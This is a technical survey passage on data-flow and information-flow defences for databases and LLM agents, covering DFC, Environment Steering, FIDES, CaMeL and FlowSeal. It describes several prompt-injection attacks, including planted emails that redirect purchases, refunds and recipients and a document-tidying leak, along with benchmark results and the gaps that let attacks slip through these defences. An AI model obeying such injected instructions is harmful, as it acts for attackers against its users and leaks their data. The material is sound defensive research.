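DAPLab's experiments support the conclusion that a judge can't check rows it doesn't have, which is narrower than DAPLab's own conclusion that models are bad at checking data flow. Better models would have the same problem unless they could query the database. A model that could would probably write something like Passant's query, and running that query directly would take less compute.

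### DataLawyer and the memory of past queries

Researchers had tried to enforce rules on how people use data before DFC. *Stop That Query!* (Upadhyaya, Anderson and colleagues, 2013) proposed a database component to enforce contractual restrictions on data such as clinical records. Upadhyaya, Balazinska and Suciu then built an enforcement system for PostgreSQL, described in *Automatic Enforcement of Data Use Policies with DataLawyer* (2015). They had surveyed 13 data providers, whose terms of use averaged 4,489 words. Navteq prohibited customers from combining its maps with any other data, and Yelp allowed sites to show its ratings beside those of other providers but not to blend them.

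DataLawyer keeps a usage log with three tables, which record who ran each query, which columns it used, and which input rows contributed to each output row. A policy is an SQL query that searches the log for violations. If it finds any, DataLawyer rejects the user's query with an error message. For a database of intensive-care patients, one policy rejects any query with an output row derived from fewer than 10 patients' data. DFC can express that rule too. Another policy allows at most 10 students to query the patient table in any 14-day period. DFC's single-query policies can't enforce this limit by themselves because it depends on earlier queries.

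The log grows with every query, so DataLawyer deletes entries that can no longer affect any policy check, such as those older than 14 days in the rule about students. With this and other shortcuts, the fastest policies to check added almost no time to long queries, while the slowest added up to two or three times the query's own running time. Summers and Wu put DataLawyer's slowdown at more than 100% for all queries when it captures provenance. However, it often avoids capturing provenance, either because the policy doesn't mention it or because a faster check has already shown that the policy doesn't apply to the user.

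DataLawyer can only accept or reject a whole query, whereas DFC can also remove or correct individual rows. An agent that issues hundreds of related queries needs some of DFC's speed and some of DataLawyer's memory.

Upadhyaya and colleagues designed DataLawyer for honest users who have trouble remembering the terms. They warn that a malicious user with enough patience could extract the entire database without breaking any policy. The `CASE` query about user 7 suggests that the same caution applies to DFC.

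### Beyond a single monotonic query

DFC doesn't yet cover queries with negation or recursion. Negation is difficult because an output can depend on rows that aren't there. If a manager asks for all employees with no entry in the disciplinary records, every name in the answer reveals something about those records, yet no row from them contributed to it. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) describes polynomials as the most general form of provenance for positive queries, which don't subtract one table from another. *ProvSQL* (2025) needs an extra operation for subtraction, and Summers and Wu cite research showing that no single way of modelling it is the most expressive. They leave the problem to future work. Until it is solved, a firm whose agent writes its own SQL would do best to refuse queries that Passant can't analyse, though this would also block some legitimate ones.

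Another weakness is that Passant sits outside the database engine. Summers and Wu's first design principle is that the engine itself should guarantee the policies, but Passant rewrites queries before they reach it. This makes Passant portable, since no engine needs modifying. It also lets a program with the database password connect directly and skip the check, so the firm has to make Passant the only route to the database, as with a tool gateway.

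The most serious gap for agents is that each policy covers only one query at a time. Suppose the tax agent copies all the receipts into a table called `Draft`, then fills `Expenses` from `Draft`. The second query doesn't read `Receipts`, so the meal rule doesn't apply and the full cost of every dinner goes through. The grounding rule would catch this because it requires a contributing row from `Receipts` itself, but it would also reject an agent that used `Draft` legitimately to organise its work. DAPLab lists the problem among its next research steps. A solution would have to carry the provenance of each row in `Draft` over to the expenses made from it.

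In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers and colleagues suggest starting with conditions whose violations later queries can't repair. If a rule requires every contributing value to be above 10 and one is 8, adding more rows never removes the violation, so the system can reject the intermediate result immediately. The privacy rule is harder because a subtotal for one user breaks it but may later become part of a permitted total for the whole department.

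Subtracting one permitted answer from another can also reveal a secret, as with the average salaries in INGRES. In an example from *Agentic Data Environments*, a department's total travel expenses and the same total without one employee both satisfy the privacy rule, but their difference reveals that employee's expenses. DataLawyer's log records which rows contributed to each total, so a policy could look for two totals that differ by one person. DFC has no such record, and the agent can do the subtraction in its prompt, where Passant has no query to rewrite.

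## Data-flow policy applied to tool calls

Passant can check a query because the query names the tables it reads. A call to `send_email` contains only an address and some text, and doesn't show where either came from. *Environment Steering* (Summers et al.) adapts Data Flow Control to such calls by treating the agent's harness as a small database.

### A pending call as an insert

Each tool has an input table, with a column for each argument, and an output table for its results. Another table holds details of the user's request, such as a patient's name. Every row records the task and the step at which it appeared.

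When the model requests a tool call, the harness treats the request as an insert of one row into the tool's input table. It tests the row against the policies that have this table as their sink and runs the tool only if the row passes, so a refused call leaves nothing to undo. The harness also treats the final answer to the user as a call to a tool named `done` and checks it the same way. For the agent that returned Jake's healthcare records instead of Joyce's, a rule on `done` can allow a social security number in the answer only if it belongs to the patient in the request.

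In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to buy another of the T-shirts they ordered last month. The agent finds the shirt, product p1, in the order history and adds it to the cart. The shop then wants a verification code, so the agent reads the user's recent emails. One of them is an advertisement with an instruction to buy product p2. A call to buy p2 has the same form as a call to buy p1, and a ban on reading email would stop the agent from finishing its task. The two calls differ in where the product number came from, so the rule tests that:

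```
SOURCE REQUIRED ViewOrderHistoryOutput AS History
SINK CartAddProductInput AS Cart
CONSTRAINT History.product_name = 'T-Shirt'
  AND Cart.product_id = History.product_id
ON FAIL RETRY('Choose the shirt from the order history')
```

Every insert into the cart must draw on an order-history row for a T-shirt with the same product number as the call. Product p1 passes. Product p2 isn't in the history, so it fails regardless of the email's contents. But the rule doesn't restrict the quantity passed to the cart tool, so an email could still get the agent to buy ten shirts.

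### A rule for the support agent

Suppose the hosting firm wants any email to a customer to use only that customer's orders. Assume that `query_orders` returns whole rows, and that a table called `Customers` lists each tenant's address. The rule could be:

```
SOURCE REQUIRED QueryOrdersOutput AS Orders
SINK SendEmailInput AS Email
DIMENSION Customers
CONSTRAINT Email.recipient = Customers.email
  AND Orders.tenant = Customers.tenant
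ON FAIL RETRY('Use only the orders of the customer you write to')
```

Customer A asks for its total by email. The firm has no row policies in this example, so the agent has read all six orders. The model calls `send_email` with A's address and the text "You have spent 200". Treated as an insert, the call adds a row of literal values that aren't drawn from any order, so it fails even though the figure is right. The harness can't determine whether the model added up A's orders or made up the number.

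RETRY deals with this. It returns the failed rule, the message and the names of the tables from which the arguments should come, and the harness asks the model to rewrite the call in SQL:

```
INSERT INTO SendEmailInput (recipient, body)
SELECT 'owner@a.example', 'You have spent ' || SUM(amount)
FROM QueryOrdersOutput
WHERE tenant = 'A'
```

The `||` joins two pieces of text. The body's provenance is now orders 1, 2 and 3, which all belong to A, so the row passes and the tool sends the email. If the model omits the WHERE clause, B's orders also contribute to the body and the rule blocks the email. RETRY has turned an opaque call into a query that DFC can check.

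Because the rule requires every email to draw on an order, the agent can't send a greeting or a link to the help pages. Without REQUIRED, though, the rule wouldn't apply to any email whose text the model typed in. The firm would probably need a second tool for messages with fixed wording.

There is also a hole in it. The model has read order 6, and nothing stops it from putting this into the SELECT list:

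`'B has an order for 500. You have spent ' || SUM(amount)`

With the same WHERE clause, the database can trace the row only to A's orders, so the rule passes and A learns about order 6. RETRY exposes the origin of the number but not of the words around it. The firm could prevent this leak by writing the sentence itself and letting the agent fill in only the figure, or by using a row policy that stops the agent from reading B's orders.

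The rule also fails if `query_orders` returns a computed total, because the output table then contains the number 800 but no tenant. The tool would have to report which rows went into the total, and ordinary tools don't. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers et al.) suggests that tools could use MCP to declare the shape of their data flow, because returning full provenance would add too much overhead and could take up too much of the agent's prompt.

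Rules of this kind can, however, settle the case that login tokens could not, the choice between sending order 3 to A's accountant and sending it to the supplier. A rule can require that the recipient's address occur in A's request:

`CONSTRAINT contains(Request.text, Email.recipient)`

The accountant's address passes if A typed it, and the attacker's address in the supplier's email fails. A forwarded that email to the agent with a question, so the harness must store A's own words and the forwarded text in separate tables. Otherwise, the attacker's address would pass as one A typed. If A wrote only "my accountant", the rule must check the address against an address book.

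### Tests on four benchmarks

AgentDojo, on which Shi and colleagues tested Progent, has been the usual benchmark for such defences. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that it overstates how well some of them work. Only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, so a defence can do well by holding the agent to its first plan. Its data also contains few legitimate instructions, so a defence loses little by ignoring all of them. But on a real checkout page, an agent has to follow instructions such as "Please log in first".

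Li and colleagues built AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, code management on GitHub and daily life, which they combine with 28 attacks to make 560 cases. A task takes 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party. With GPT-4o and no defence, the agent completed 53.3% of the tasks without attacks, and 37.8% of attacks succeeded. The Progent defence cut successful attacks to 1.7%, but task success fell to 6.7%, although it had fallen only slightly on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues found that Progent's errors in granting access accumulated until it blocked almost every useful tool.

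Summers and colleagues compared Environment Steering with nine other defences on AgentDyn, using Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model of mid-range ability among those they tested. Six of the nine, including Progent, stopped most attacks, but the agent could finish few tasks. The other three preserved task success, but nearly as many attacks succeeded as with no defence. With Environment Steering, the agent completed 61% of the tasks and no attack succeeded.

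They then varied what happened after a violation:

| Response to a violation | Change in task success, in points |
|---|---|
| Stop the task | −36.2 |
| Return a generic message | −10.5 |
| Return the rule, an explanation and the right sources | +6.5 |

The attack success rate was about zero in all three versions, so the checks stop the attacks and the feedback helps the agent finish its task. The changes are relative to an undefended agent, which must have completed a little over 54% of the tasks. Stopping at the first violation would then reduce that to about 18%. Some of these violations were surely the agent following an attacker, but such a large drop suggests that the rules probably blocked many legitimate steps too. The specific message lets an agent recover in both cases.

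Across all four benchmarks, the average results for the models tested were:

| Benchmark | Cases | Attack success, in points | Task success, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, office tasks | 560 | −23.7 | +12.7 |
| AgentDyn | 560 | −40.9 | +6.5 |
| AgentLeak, private records | 2,000 | −66.9 | not measured |
| WildClawBench, safety tasks | 10 | −25 | +8 |

The models were Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. The averages hide some losses. Kimi completed fewer AgentDojo tasks under the rules, which were too strict, and Qwen3 did worse on WildClawBench, though that row is weak evidence because it covers only ten cases.

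### What the rules did in practice

Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, wrote separate rules for each task. Summers and colleagues corrected its rules for ten tasks by hand and gave it some of the corrected rules as examples for the remaining tasks. The model's instructions for AgentDyn include a worked example from each of the benchmark's three domains. Part of the lead over the nine other defences may therefore come from rules that fitted the benchmark well.

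The appendix lists the six rules for one task, "Please buy a smart watch for me". Five are flat bans on web pages, web forms, emails, money transfers and password changes. None of these depends on provenance, and Cedar could express them just as easily. The ban on web pages also violates the model's instructions, which were not to restrict browsing when a task names no site.

The sixth rule does concern data flow. It lets the agent add a product to the cart only if the product's number occurs in a search result that also contains the words "smart watch". The T-shirt rule compared typed columns, but in the AgentDyn tests nearly every tool's output was a single column of raw text. If a review in the search results tells the agent to buy product P025, that number also occurs in the text, so the condition holds.

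Summers and colleagues acknowledge that AgentDyn's attacks can put the information a task needs and the malicious instruction in the same document, so no source is trustworthy as a whole. They added a check in which a language model looks for planted instructions. The 0% result on AgentDyn therefore depends partly on a model's judgement, and an attacker who could fool that model might get through. The harness still runs the check on every call that the rule covers, whatever the agent does.

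On AgentLeak, the rules mostly matched text. In one case the agent has to summarise a patient's visit, and the rule forbids the answer to contain the exact contents of 13 kinds of field. An answer with "Generalized Anxiety Disorder" fails, while one with "she suffers from anxiety" passes. AgentLeak doesn't measure whether the agent completes its task, so a rule that blocked every answer would have got a perfect score.

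The attacks were not strong either. Summers and colleagues left out closed frontier models because these already resisted every attack of the kind found in the other three benchmarks. Opus 4.8 recognised one of AgentDyn's attacks as "a classic prompt-injection attack", and Li and colleagues admit that their attacks are weak against the newest models. The tests are good evidence that the method helps open-weight models against known attacks, but they don't show whether it makes the best models safer.

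The four benchmarks also contain few of the flows that justify tracking provenance, in which an agent copies, merges and forwards data over several steps. Most cases depend on a single call and its arguments. DFC checks one query at a time, and the group was surprised that this was enough to express the requirements of all four.

### Where exact provenance ends

A database engine computes every output row, so it can list the rows that went into it. A language model's output may depend on anything in its prompt, and no code specifies which parts it used, so exact provenance is already lost when the model writes `'You have spent 200'`. This is the main objection to carrying data-flow rules over to agents, and Summers and colleagues accept that DFC has no built-in way to represent the step inside the model.

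An agent can leak a secret even without writing it. In another attack that Shim and colleagues based on the case of Emily and her former husband's diagnosis, Emily creates a shared page that mixes true and invented entries about him. She asks the agent to tidy the page by deleting whatever doesn't match its records. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the entries it leaves are the true ones. This was the most successful of their three attacks on the elaborate consent prompt. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey of how to trace agents' actions, makes the general point that harm can come from influence as well as content.

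Researchers have tried three workarounds. They label the model's output as derived from all of its input, require the model to name its sources, or check the output without tracing its origin.

### Labelling everything the model saw

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a system from Microsoft that attaches two labels to each piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. Text that draws on two pieces of data is trusted only if both are, and its permitted readers are those on both lists. If *S*(*x*) is the set of permitted readers of *x*, then

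*S*(*xy*) = *S*(*x*) ∩ *S*(*y*)

FIDES assumes that the model's output draws on everything in its prompt. Ordinary code then checks each call before the tool runs. A call with serious consequences must come from trusted data. A call that sends *x* to a set of recipients *R* must satisfy

*R* ⊆ *S*(*x*)

At the hosting firm, A's orders would be labeled with the readers {A, firm} and B's with {B, firm}. Once the model has read both, only the firm may read its output. The agent then can't leak B's orders to A, even through the typed-in sentence that slipped past the DFC rule. However, it also can't send A a greeting, a problem researchers call label creep.

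FIDES limits the creep by hiding data from the model. If a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation's, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. To explain the supplier's email, the agent passes the variable to a second, quarantined model that has no tools, and FIDES stores the answer in another variable. The main model can pass that answer to A without reading it. An attacker could still spoil the explanation, but couldn't make the agent send order 6 to anyone.

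Sometimes the agent must know what an email contains before it can choose its next step. The quarantined model can then answer a fixed yes-or-no question, and a policy may accept the answer because an attacker can do little with a single bit.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An agent with no protection fell for 152 attacks. Hiding data without checking calls reduced this to 21, and with the checks no attack succeeded. The share of tasks completed, without attacks, was:

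| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and checks, nothing hidden | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with labels, checks and hidden data | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES completes an average of 50% of tasks across the four columns, compared with 42% for labels alone and 84% with no protection. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, handled the variables better, and both models are old now. Some failures will remain even with better models, though, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids.

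The labels also made tasks easier for the agent to finish. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted only the fields that at least one AgentDojo attack used. A firm doesn't know in advance where attackers will write, so it would have to mark more fields, and its agent would finish fewer tasks.

Their formal guarantee covers the direct copying of data but not information that leaks through the agent's choices, such as which tool it calls. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which presents a rival system called NeuroTaint, tested this weakness and reports that FIDES missed 23 of 40 flows that ran through the agent's choices, while NeuroTaint missed 3. FIDES also raised a false alarm in 94 of 140 cases in which nothing flowed, compared with one for NeuroTaint, so crude labels can be too strict as well as too loose.

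CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, is stricter about what the planning model may see. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend it, describes how CaMeL works. The planning model reads only the user's request and writes a complete program for the task in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. A quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text, and the interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each call, a policy function receives the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. The supplier's email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model finishes writing it before any model reads the email.

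*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task success. On AgentDyn, Li and colleagues found that it stopped every attack but completed no tasks with any of four models. CaMeL's programs are written in advance, so they can't adapt when, for example, a shop asks for a login halfway through. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends a purpose-built language for these programs, because Python's dynamic types, exceptions and ability to inspect itself make it hard to prove where data can go.

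FIDES and CaMeL assume that every input reaches the output. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, measured how often this is wrong for calls to language models in open-source programs from 2,103 families of repositories. Between 12% and 14% of the inputs never reached the output, because the model ignored them, couldn't use them or refused the request. Their tool reads the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each position in the text draws on earlier ones.

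Xu and colleagues proved that a small change to an input can affect the output only through this attention. They also proved that weak attention doesn't rule out influence, and a model can attend strongly to an input it doesn't use. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which inputs matter. When they set it to miss about 1% of real flows, it removed 44% to 66% of the false ones. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels and let no attack through.

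That would reduce much of the creep and add a fifth of a second or less to each call. But the 1% is an average over calls that resemble the training examples. An attacker has reason to write text that doesn't resemble them, and can keep trying until an influence goes undetected. Costa and colleagues mention a safer method by Siddiqui and colleagues, which identifies the messages that influenced an answer and then regenerates the answer from those alone. The second answer can't copy from messages the model didn't receive, but the method requires extra computation.

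### Naming sources and checking values

RETRY requires the model to name its sources. The provenance of values the model selects from a table is then exact, because the database runs the SELECT itself. Each refusal requires at least one more model call, and the model must write correct SQL.

The model still chooses the rows after reading everything else. Suppose the support agent can also issue refunds, and A asks for a refund on order 1, which cost 40. A malicious email causes the model to refund order 3 instead, which cost 100, using a query that selects order 3 from A's own orders. The rule allows the refund because each value comes from the right table, even though the attacker chose the order. The policy must therefore also check that the order number matches A's request.

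That last condition compares a value in the call with a value in a trusted record, so the value's provenance doesn't matter. The T-shirt rule works largely the same way, since a number the model guessed still passes if it matches the shirt's. Such checks are deterministic and take little compute, and they suit account numbers, addresses and amounts. They need a record that contains the right value, which exists for a refund but not for the wording of an email.

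Checking free text against a policy requires a person or a program to read it. FlowSeal, an interceptor by Shim and colleagues, starts from a register of sensitive records that lists each record's owner and permitted recipients, and it tracks which records the agent has read. When the agent writes to a recipient without prior approval, a separate model compares the text with those records and returns only SAFE or BLOCKED. Under FlowSeal, the tidying attack obtained 2.3% of the sensitive items instead of 75.6%. In a small trial on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the same attack obtained nothing, compared with 34.7% under a defence that only advised the agent.

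FlowSeal depends heavily on the separate model. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that blocked every message to an unapproved recipient, the agent completed none of its ordinary tasks. With a rule that allowed every such message, the shared-document attack obtained 24.9% of the items. FlowSeal thus combines a deterministic trigger with a model judge that can make mistakes, much like Environment Steering on AgentDyn.

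FlowSeal also withholds data that should be shared. In another test, the recipient made a legitimate request and the owner of the data was ready to consent. Agents with prompt-based defences or an output filter disclosed between 61% and 86% of the items, while FlowSeal's agent disclosed only 32.7%, mainly because it asked for consent less often. Runs with FlowSeal cost about a fifth more than runs with no defence and took 37% longer.

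Other work extends labels to general-purpose tools. *Flowsh* (2026) presents a command shell with information-flow control, and several FIDES researchers have worked on a version for browsers. A shell or browser gives an agent many more ways to move data than a set of two tools does, so treating every input as an influence should have greater drawbacks there.

If a row policy keeps B's orders out of the agent's prompt, nothing the model writes, chooses or deletes can reveal them to A, and the hosting firm doesn't have to trace what the model did. The firm can't withhold A's own order 3 or the supplier's email in the same way, because the agent needs to read the order and explain the email, possibly in the same conversation. From then on, the firm must rely on labels, matching records or another model's assessment of the text.
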